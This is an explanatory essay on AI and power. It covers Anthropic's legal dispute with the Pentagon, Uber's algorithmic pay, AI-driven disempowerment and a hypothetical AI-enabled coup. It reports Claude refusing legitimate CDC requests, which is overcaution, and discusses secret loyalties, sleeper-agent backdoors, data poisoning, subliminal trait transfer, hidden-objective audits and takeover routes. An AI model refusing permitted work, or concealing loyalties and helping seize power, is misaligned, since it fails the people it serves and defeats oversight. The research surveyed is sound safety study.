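A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks people without a human approving each strike. Against a foreign army, such weapons could save soldiers' lives or react to an attack faster than a person could. They could also let a government use force against its own citizens without needing soldiers to obey, which would remove an important obstacle to a coup.

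Amodei has warned in public about "AI-enabled totalitarianism", but in the negotiations Anthropic's objection to these weapons was mostly practical. It told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. The company also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could eventually resolve both concerns. But Anthropic's main objection to mass surveillance gets stronger as models improve, because more capable models make closer surveillance possible.

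### Who should set the limits

The government's case rests on accountability. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but the public did not elect Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials accountable to the president and the public must make decisions about war. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

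Some evidence supports this concern. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack could not wait for that call. In 2025 Claude also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the commercial model instead of the government version. Anthropic helped fix the problem, but the refusals show that restrictions written for the public can obstruct legitimate government work.

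A company that refuses to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe is not taking control of military decisions, and Anthropic did not dispute that the Pentagon makes those decisions. It said it had never objected to a particular operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. He argued that some uses were unsafe or undemocratic, and that Congress wrote the surveillance laws before AI made mass surveillance so easy.

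"All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, and people who don't know they are being watched can't challenge those decisions. The National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls for years under a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act. A leak revealed the programme in 2013, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the act had never authorised it.

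The government's argument is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it does not justify banning a military contractor from using Claude for unrelated work. Lawfare, a legal publication, similarly accepted some of the concerns about Claude's reliability as a military product but found serious legal problems with what Trump and Hegseth did.

Anthropic's argument supports refusing a contract more than it supports relying on a company to protect the public. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions during the talks, and new managers or a need for money could lead it to give up the rest. Anyone who wants a lasting limit therefore has reason to object to leaving the decision to either side. Lazar's point about contact-tracing apps, that a sensible decision can still be someone else's to make, also applies here. This decision most plausibly belongs to Congress, which can debate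 the limits in public and bind every supplier and agency at once.

### Why the courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. Lin considered the law that defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. By the summer the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models through a back door. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it did not trust Anthropic. Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition, and that the government had denied it a fair chance to respond before acting.

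Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court majority as finding "ample support" for the view that Claude presented a security risk covered by a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority took seriously the possibility that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

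The courts disagreed only partly because they were applying different laws. Both also had to decide whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, or responded to its refusal to change the contract. Government lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without commenting publicly. The appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation, but Lin accepted it. She noted that the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. In his memo, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

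The memo is strong evidence that the criticism mattered. It is harder to know what would have happened without the criticism, because Hegseth had threatened the designation before Amodei's statement but after weeks of press coverage.

After the two rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. But Lin struck down the other designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic. Anthropic requested a rehearing, arguing that the appeals court had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the full court to grant the request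 because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he could choose from many other suppliers. By May he had deals with eight companies to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, OpenAI, the startup Reflection and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The Pentagon described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use", according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). Curry (2026) reports in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* that the agreement with OpenAI, SpaceX and Google allows "any lawful use".

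The contracts may contain limits that these phrases leave out. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, quoted in Lin's order. His company was losing the work that OpenAI had just won, and outsiders cannot check who was right. In a July letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the contracts' safeguards.

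Anthropic's refusal therefore did little to restrain the Pentagon. The Pentagon lost a model that its secretary admired, but it found other suppliers within about two months. Because it uses several, no single company can easily withhold something the military needs. One supplier, Reflection, makes open models, which a government could keep running even if the developer objected.

Refusing was much more expensive for Anthropic. The company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if all the measures stood, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the government's actions. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, which gives suppliers that agree with Anthropic a strong reason not to say so.

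A company has more bargaining power when nobody else has a comparable product. In April, while the dispute was in court, the White House was discussing cooperation on Claude Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. But a government that badly needs one company's model has more reason to use the law to take it, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act showed. If several leading developers all refused the same uses, they would be harder to replace than one, at least until open models were good enough.

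### Putting the limits into law

Congress could restrict the data that agencies collect, instead of the models they use to analyze it. In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal data without a court order, but the bill did not become law. A rule like this would apply whichever company supplied the AI, but it would not cover records the government already holds, such as tax files and border photographs. For those, Congress would have to limit how agencies combine and search records, perhaps by requiring a warrant before an agency uses a model to build a profile of an American.

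A 2023 Pentagon directive requires developers to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress's approval. Congress could pass a law requiring a person to approve each attack on people, though it might make an exception for defence against incoming missiles. In 2023, members of both parties proposed a narrower law to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control.

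Congress could also amend the procurement laws so that a supplier's openly stated terms do not count as a supply-chain risk. Henderson already reads the 2018 law this way. The Pentagon could still reject those terms and buy elsewhere, but it could not blacklist a company for proposing them.

Any of these limits would need someone to enforce it. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and the public has even less information. Without records of how agencies use AI, a ban on mass surveillance would depend on the agencies' honesty. Congress could require them to record what they ask AI systems to do and give an independent inspector access to those records, including on classified networks.

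## Employers and workers, from pay algorithms to full automation

Companies can also hide how an AI system works from people who depend on it for a living. In Britain, Uber's software sets each passenger's fare and each driver's pay, and the driver sees only the pay. Drivers still have some power over Uber, because its business stops if nobody drives. If AI could do most people's work, those people would lose this kind of power over employers. Some researchers think governments would then also have less reason to serve their citizens.

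### How Uber sets fares and pay

Uber originally charged British passengers by time and distance and kept a fixed share of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%, so drivers earned more whenever passengers paid more. That ended with "dynamic pricing", which Uber introduced in London in February 2023 and across the country by the summer. The fare and the driver's pay now vary independently, according to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025). Uber calculates both from where and when the trip takes place, how likely the passenger or driver is to cancel, and other factors it does not disclose.

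In 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on how to target "different trips to different drivers", based partly on the drivers' past behaviour. Such a system could learn which drivers will accept low pay, but the study did not establish that Uber's system does this.

Uber drivers can see what a trip will pay before they accept it, but they can't see what the passenger is paying, and the company bars them from asking. Since around the end of 2024, the app has shown them Uber's average share for the week, but not its share of each fare.

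### What happened to drivers' pay

The Oxford team worked with Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers. They analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
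| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber keeps per hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and compare the years before and after the change. Drivers still had to cover fuel, insurance and other costs. The last row compares longer periods, and the paper mentions no adjustment for inflation, so rising prices may account for part of that 38% increase.

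The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available, but Uber still pays them only from when they set off to collect a passenger. The two pay figures imply that paid time fell from about 60% of drivers' working hours to 53%. Had it stayed at 60%, hourly pay would have fallen by about 66p instead of £3.14. Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits, which the pricing algorithm may not have caused. Uber had also taken on many new drivers, and keeping them waiting costs the company almost nothing.

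The change in Uber's share is easier to attribute to the new pricing. Uber now takes a larger percentage of expensive fares, so it can keep more money even if its average percentage stays the same. Suppose it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The average of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. On some real trips it took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger paid.

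Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Pay also seemed to become harder to predict. A statistical model trained on trips from 2021 predicted pay in 2022 well, but a model trained on 2022 did worse for 2023 than guessing the average. Yet one trained on 2017 predicted 2023 fairly well. Uber had changed its records in 2022, so some of the apparent unpredictability may come from the data. A model trained on 2023 worked well for 2024, which suggests that experienced drivers could eventually learn the new pattern.

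The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from the effects of changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. Its volunteers were a tiny fraction of Uber's 100,000 British drivers, and drivers with complaints may have been more likely to volunteer.

Uber said it did "not recognise the figures" and called some of the claims "totally false", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It said its average weekly share had been stable for several years. That is compatible with the unchanged mean in the study, although Uber calculates its share differently, subtracting passenger discounts and some fees. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber also said its British drivers had earned over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, more than in the same period of 2024.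 Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people are driving.

### Data rights and the European directive

The researchers could see the fares because British and EU law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange requested the data on the drivers' behalf. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files with no common trip number, so the team had to match fares to payments by their times. For about a year before dynamic pricing, the passenger fares were missing. Getting a reply often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers.

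The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, objects that drivers' pay depends on processes they "cannot see, influence or meaningfully challenge". Pooling data helps drivers see how their pay is set but does not give them a say in it.

European law also restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts without properly informing them or having a person adequately review the decision. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The fine came years after some of the drivers lost their income, and Uber said it would appeal.

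The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe its main rules:

- If a platform controls people's work, the law presumes they are employees unless the company proves otherwise.
- The platform must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a person can decide to suspend or dismiss them.
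- The platform must consult workers' representatives before changing its systems, and give workers a private channel in which to organise.

Workers can also ask for a person to review other significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

Employee status would bring the minimum wage and other protections, which could matter more to a driver than an explanation of the algorithm. But the directive takes effect through national laws, and Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that all but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline. The four were Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, Lithuania. Germany had not published a draft. The directive does not apply in Britain, so it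 would not help the drivers in the Oxford study.

### Where workers' power comes from

Workers have power over an employer when they can withhold work it needs. One Uber driver who refuses a trip has very little power, because another driver is waiting nearby. If every driver in London logged off together, Uber would lose a day's fares there. Workers therefore need to organise, and an algorithm can make that harder. Simet and Bacciarelli write that in 2020 an Italian court ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced workers' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

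AI could weaken even a strike that everyone joins. Suppose an hour of driving is worth £30 to a platform, and drivers could earn £12 an hour elsewhere. They bargain as a group, but the platform could replace them all with self-driving cars at a cost of C pounds an hour. The most it will pay is £30 or C, whichever is lower. If the two sides settle halfway between that limit and £12, then:

Wage = (12 + the lower of 30 and C) ÷ 2

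| Cost of replacing a driver, per hour | Most the platform will pay | Driver's wage | Left for the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | £30 | £21 | £9 |
| £24 | £24 | £18 | £12 |
| £16 | £16 | £14 | £16 |
| £12 | £12 | £12 | £18 |
| £10 | £10 | No deal | £20 |

As the cost of a driverless car falls from £40 to £16, drivers lose a third of their pay, even though the platform has not replaced any of them. Counting job losses therefore misses some of the power that AI has taken from workers. A minimum wage of £14 would protect drivers' pay at first, but once a driverless car cost less than that, the platform would have a reason to replace them.

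AI in other industries could also reduce what drivers can earn elsewhere. If that fell from £12 to £8 an hour and a replacement cost £16, drivers would get £12 instead of £14.

Better software can also raise wages. If it made an hour of driving worth £40 and a replacement still cost £40, the wage would rise from £21 to £26. The customer-support assistant that passed skilled workers' methods to newcomers could raise pay because it made staff more productive, but it could also lower pay because it probably made experienced staff easier to replace.

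### If employers no longer needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) and *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extend this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that companies and governments serve ordinary people largely because they need those people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI could supply these things more cheaply, that reason would disappear, even if nobody planned it.

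Drago and Laine mainly expect the owners of AI and the governments that tax them to become more powerful. Kulveit and colleagues also consider a future in which people lose power to AI systems that make most decisions, and no human group is really in charge.

Both arguments begin with AI replacing most human labour. American workers have received about 60% of national output for more than a century, despite repeated automation. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to others, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI could learn the new tasks too. Competition would push companies to use it, and people would have less reason to train for jobs they expected to lose. In a simple model in their paper, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so good wages today would not rule out a later collapse.

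The weakest premise of these scenarios is that AI will become cheaper than people at almost everything, including physical work and jobs where customers want a human. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. New kinds of work could also appear, but in the bargaining example they would help workers only if AI could not do them cheaply too. Drago and Laine accept that parents may always want human teachers, but reply that nobody would have a reason to fund the schools. Their reply assumes that ordinary people have already lost their income and political influence, so it cannot explain how they lose them.

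Early data do not show a general collapse in employment. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) compared Danish workers' use of chatbots with official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. However, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll data and found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in those occupations did not see the same decline. A slump in technology hiring may explain some of the fall. Both studies predate the models of 2026, so they provide little evidence of how much work AI can replace now.

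If wages fell, companies that sell to ordinary people would lose customers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. Drago and Laine expect businesses and governments to trade more with one another, in things like energy, land and computing power. The argument depends on most people having no income besides wages, but many own homes or have pensions invested in shares, and governments could tax AI profits and share out the money.

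Kulveit and colleagues allow that people might live well while controlling a shrinking part of the economy, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities. Group B lost its plot of land to the richer group A in a similar way.

### If governments no longer needed taxpayers

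Governments that tax wages have a financial reason to provide schools, roads and fair courts, because these help people earn more. "Rentier states" get much of their money from a resource such as oil instead, and often neglect their citizens. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine compare AI to that oil. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would take a rise in the company share towards the oil states' figures as a sign that the curse had begun.

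But revenue is only one of the two reasons they give for governments to care about people. The other is that people can remove a government by voting or revolting. Democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work but do vote.

Even autocracies with similar wealth can behave very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who think threats of revolt lead some rulers to build welfare states. Drago and Laine say AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that threat.

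Norway is a better precedent for democracies. It had stable elections and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its people have benefited greatly from the oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Today's established democracies would likewise have their institutions in place before AI transformed their economies.

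Still, oil tests only part of the argument, because Norway's government always needed people to run its offices, serve in its army and earn most of its revenue. No country has yet had a government that needs citizens for none of these, so the outcome is unknown.

### If votes lost their force

People who lose their jobs keep their votes, and a majority without wages would have a strong reason to vote for a share of AI's profits. But Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue and matter less. Politicians would rely on AI for advice and for drafting laws that few people could understand, while companies spent their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. AI could also replace soldiers and officials who might refuse orders.

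This could happen only if voters failed to protect their influence while they still could. That is the most doubtful premise in this part of the argument, but it is not absurd. Each change might bring something people wanted, such as less crime or better public services, and a country that limited AI might fall behind its rivals. The danger may not be obvious at any single moment.

Redistribution also has a drawback. If a government taxed AI and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Pensioners seem to live safely with a similar dependence, but the comparison with a fully automated economy is weaker because their governments still need the workers whose taxes fund the pensions.

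A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong made a different objection, arguing that AI capable of automating the whole economy would already be dangerous, so people might lose control of it before job losses became the main problem. If so, Drago and Laine would be wrong about which danger comes first.

### Sharing ownership

Instead of relying on wages, people could own part of the AI economy. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. A 3% return would pay each of them about $9,000 a year, which is useful but far less than a typical wage. A similar AI fund would have to be much larger to replace most people's pay.

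It would also matter who controlled the shares. The Norwegian state owns the oil fund, so citizens depend on the government to manage it well. Shares in people's own names would be harder for a government to cancel than a yearly payment, though the owners would still need courts that protect property. Voting shares would also give the owners some say over the companies.

The shares would have to include new companies as well as today's leaders. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who began the Industrial Revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring people to oversee important decisions. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary, because companies and countries could gain by avoiding them.

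### Bargaining over data

AI developers still need information that people produce, which gives those people something to withhold. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers, artists and others form organisations to negotiate with developers. These organisations could bargain over payment, permitted uses of the information, and what developers must report.

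A single journalist has little leverage because a developer can train its model on someone else's articles, which are a cheap replacement in terms of the wage formula. An organisation representing most journalists would make replacement much more expensive, as a strike by every driver does.

Competition law could hinder this kind of bargaining, since rivals who agree on a price may be breaking the same rules that RealPage's landlords allegedly broke. Vincent and colleagues therefore want governments to create "safe harbours", or clear exemptions, for it. They also call for better ways to estimate how much particular data improve a model, so that both sides know what they are negotiating over. They doubt that regulation would be enough by itself, because AI companies have so much political influence. Open models might not be enough either, if the best models stay closed or only people with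 capital can profit from the open ones.

The plan has weaknesses. Developers already have copies of a vast amount of older material, and some producers might sell separately for a quick profit. Uber drivers can pool copies of their data, but they can't withhold the originals from Uber without giving up work. Collective bargaining should work best for new information that a model cannot produce, such as local reporting or scientific measurements.

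Even this leverage could fade if AI learned to gather such information. Organisations that have this information now might do better to ask for shares in AI companies than for yearly fees, because a developer could stop paying the fees once it no longer needed their data.

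## A hypothetical coup carried out with AI

People who stage a coup intend to gain or keep power, whereas employers who automate usually want to cut costs, and any power their workers lose is a side effect. In a coup, a small group takes control of a state illegally, or a leader already in office breaks the law to keep or extend power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, carry out a coup in an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems.

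Nobody is known to have tried to carry out a coup with AI. The case for taking the possibility seriously is based on how ordinary coups fail, a few laboratory experiments, and much speculation about future AI.

### Why plotters need other people

A ruler depends on other people to patrol the capital, run the ministries and keep the power stations going, and those people can refuse. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers got inside anyway and voted against the decree within about three hours. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed.

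The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will stop it. Suppose each participant independently has a 1% chance of ending the plot by refusing or raising the alarm.

| People who must cooperate | Chance that nobody ends the plot |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

Participants in a real coup watch one another. Soldiers tend to go along with a coup if they expect it to succeed and hold back if they expect it to fail, so support can build or collapse quickly. But a plotter who needs 500 people still has a much harder job than one who needs five.

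AI could reduce the number of people needed to carry out a coup. A thousand copies of one model would probably all respond to an order in the same way, so they count as roughly one participant rather than a thousand. The plotter would gain a whole workforce without persuading anyone if the model was trained to obey, and lose it all at once if the model was trained to refuse, so a great deal depends on who controls the training.

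AI workers could also protect a new ruler after the coup. Strikes and civil disobedience work because a country cannot run without the people who take part. Davidson and colleagues think AI could keep the country running without them, and could also replace the ruler's supporters, who might otherwise switch sides.

Existing systems, such as the facial recognition that Chinese police use, have not come close to this.

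### Armed forces that answer to one person

The simplest way to remove the people who might refuse is to replace them with AI that openly obeys a leader. Davidson and colleagues worry most about this in the armed forces. Soldiers in a democracy have a duty to disobey plainly illegal orders, and some of them do, but developers would have to design an autonomous drone or robot to refuse such orders. A powerful head of state could press for military AI that puts the leader's commands above the law.

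Generals have good reasons to be careful with autonomous weapons, which could fail in battle or fall into enemy hands. But caution also seems dangerous if a rival country's machines react faster than any human can. Davidson and colleagues expect this competition to push militaries to adopt autonomous systems before they have adequate safeguards.

A coup using autonomous weapons could succeed even if they had replaced only a small part of the army. Some past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. It therefore matters whose orders autonomous weapons follow as soon as an army deploys its first few units of them.

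A plotter might not need official command of military robots, because someone with a strong enough advantage in hacking could take over those already deployed. A sudden seizure of this kind would need much less public support than a new government normally does, since it would not rely on soldiers with their own views about who should govern.

### Presidential power and democratic backsliding

Many democracies decline without military force, as an elected leader weakens the courts, the press and the electoral system step by step. The leader can often defend each step as legal. Political scientists call this democratic backsliding. A leader with much better AI than anyone else could use it to plan political strategy, produce propaganda and find gaps in a constitution's protections. AI loyal to the leader, placed in government offices, could also help with surveillance, censorship and the targeting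 of opponents. Davidson and colleagues think this could end in what they call an executive coup.

Americans have long argued about how much control a president should have over the government. In 1973 the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. published *The Imperial Presidency*, about the growth of presidential power. In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) draws on that history to argue that human limitations held back past presidents even as they gained power, and that AI removes those limitations. The title plays on the "unitary executive", a legal theory that the Constitution puts the whole executive branch under the president's control.

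In practice, a president can personally review very few of the government's decisions. The US government has around two million civilian employees. If each makes ten decisions a day, they make 20 million in total. A president who read one a minute for ten hours would get through 600, or 0.003%. This leaves officials plenty of room to use their own judgement, delay an instruction or ask a lawyer whether it is legal. An AI system could compare every decision with the president's stated wishes and report or reverse those that differed.

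An AI system that removed all of officials' independence would do some good for democracy. People vote for a president because they want certain policies, and officials who quietly ignore those policies frustrate the voters as well as the president. But the same independence lets an official refuse to open a baseless investigation of a political opponent, and the system would remove that too.

Rozenshtein's claim that AI eliminates the constraints is too strong if it means all of them. Judges can still strike down an order, Congress can still withhold money, and state governments run the elections. A president would also have opinions on only a tiny share of those 20 million decisions. For the rest, the AI would have to guess what the president would want, and whoever shaped its guesses would have a good deal of power too.

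### Loyalties that nobody can see

Lawmakers and generals would probably object to an army that openly answered to one person. They might not notice a secret loyalty, which is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its official users. The system might follow the law and do useful work for years, and help that person or group only at a critical moment.

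An AI workforce could consist of millions of copies of a few models, so a secret loyalty planted in those models would spread to every office that used them, far beyond the reach of a single human spy. Foreign governments or officials might try to plant one, but Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects present the greatest risk, especially if they have already replaced their own staff with AI that obeys them. Few or no employees would then be left to notice. Each generation of models could help build the next and pass on the loyalty, eventually to models used by the military.

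Their report illustrates this with a story set in 2030. The US government puts all its most advanced AI development into one project under a Dr Nathan Reeves. He replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has the AI make all later systems secretly loyal to him. Security tests don't detect this because the project's abilities have outgrown everyone else's. When the president moves towards a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

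A lot has to go wrong for the coup in this story to happen. The government has to create a single project and give one man broad authority over it. He has to dismiss the other researchers without anyone stopping him, outside testers have to be much weaker than the project, and the military has to deploy robots that no officer can override. People could make each of these decisions differently, and most of them come well before the coup.

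Reeves also starts without a plan to take power. He wants to stop others from misusing a dangerous technology, and his AI adviser suggests how. Screening the leaders of AI projects for obvious ambition would therefore not have caught him.

### Experiments on hidden behaviour

People can deliberately give a model hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well normally and badly when a particular cue appeared. Ordinary safety training afterwards did not reliably remove the bad behaviour. One method, which rewarded the models for behaving well in situations meant to provoke them, sometimes left it better hidden.

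In 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues studied how such behaviour could get into a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they slipped harmful documents into the text that models learned from. A bigger model trained on far more text did not need many more of these documents than a small one, so a large training set gives little protection. The planted behaviour was only to produce gibberish in response to a cue, which is very different from loyalty to a person.

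In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A second model trained on the data picked up the same preference if both models had started from the same base model, but generally didn't otherwise. This result gives some support to the idea that one generation of models could pass a trait to the next without leaving anything in the data for a human reader to find, though a liking for owls is much simpler than a plan to help someone seize power.

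Attempts to detect hidden objectives in AI models have had mixed results. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the programs that graded it, and to hide this from users. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams, which could examine the model's internal workings and training data, succeeded within three days. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. Companies that let outside auditors use a model but not inspect it therefore make hidden objectives harder to find.

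*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, broadened the test. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country, which the models do not reveal when asked directly. The team used an AI agent to investigate the models. The agent's success varied a lot with how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and the behaviour was harder to find in models with extra training against confessing. Some detection tools that worked well on their own did little to help the agent.

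In all these studies, the people who planted the behaviour wanted to learn whether others could find it. A plotter would want it to stay hidden and might have better AI than the auditors. Auditors in a real case, though, could question employees and examine company records, and would have more than three days. The experiments make secret loyalties plausible, but they don't show that anyone could keep a complicated one hidden through years of use.

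### How a short lead could become a large one

Exclusive access to a very capable model could also help a plotter. Anthropic's early control of Claude Mythos was a real but limited case, and its lead lasted only months. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) asks what would happen if an equally long lead came when AI was doing most AI research.

She begins with defence. Software developers already rely on AI to find and repair flaws that other AI could exploit. In future, auditors might need AI to detect AI-run fraud, and police might need it to stop drone attacks. These defenders would need AI roughly as good as the attacker's. They have it at present because the leading AI companies have stayed within a few months of one another.

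But a lead of a few months could come to matter much more. If a company's research sped up as soon as its AI matched human researchers, a company that reached this point three months before its nearest rival would extend its lead during those months. The table shows how far ahead it would be when the rival reached the same point, measured by how long that progress would have taken at the old pace.

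| How much AI speeds up research | Size of the three-month lead |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 3 months of progress |
| 3 times | 9 months |
| 10 times | 2.5 years |
| 30 times | 7.5 years |

A 7.5-year lead could make everyone else's defences useless. Cotra imagines a point when people would have to rely on Claude to protect themselves from Claude.

The company could then sell its AI to the government, so that the police and the armed forces came to depend on it. If the company had trained the AI to follow its chief executive instead of the official chain of command, the government would in effect be full of double agents. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons. Cotra thinks these weapons could plausibly threaten the US military.

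She acknowledges that her argument depends heavily on the speed of progress. The table is based on a sudden jump, but gradual progress would give rivals time to adjust. A thirtyfold speed-up in research may also not be achievable, because even the cleverest researcher needs computing power and time to run experiments. Rivals could also catch up by hiring the leader's staff, working out its methods from its products or stealing the model.

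### One estimate of the danger

In November 2026 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published a set of estimates by a pseudonymous author in its newsletter. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%.

The 23% figure is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on developers solving the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. The overall chance is lower for anyone who doubts either condition. For example, someone who gives superintelligence a 70% chance, and alignment a 60% chance if superintelligence comes, would arrive at about 10% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.23). That excludes any takeover in a world where alignment was only partly solved.

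Most of the 23% involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler would not need a coup at home and could use the lead to dominate other countries. In the other, a democratic head of government joins forces with a leading AI company. The company would provide the AI, and the head of government would provide legal authority and an army.

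Routes led by the head of an AI company come to about 8%. According to nonplus, the figure is low mainly because the government of the company's home country would be able to spot the threat and intervene. An alliance with a head of government would weaken this obstacle, which helps explain why it ranks much higher.

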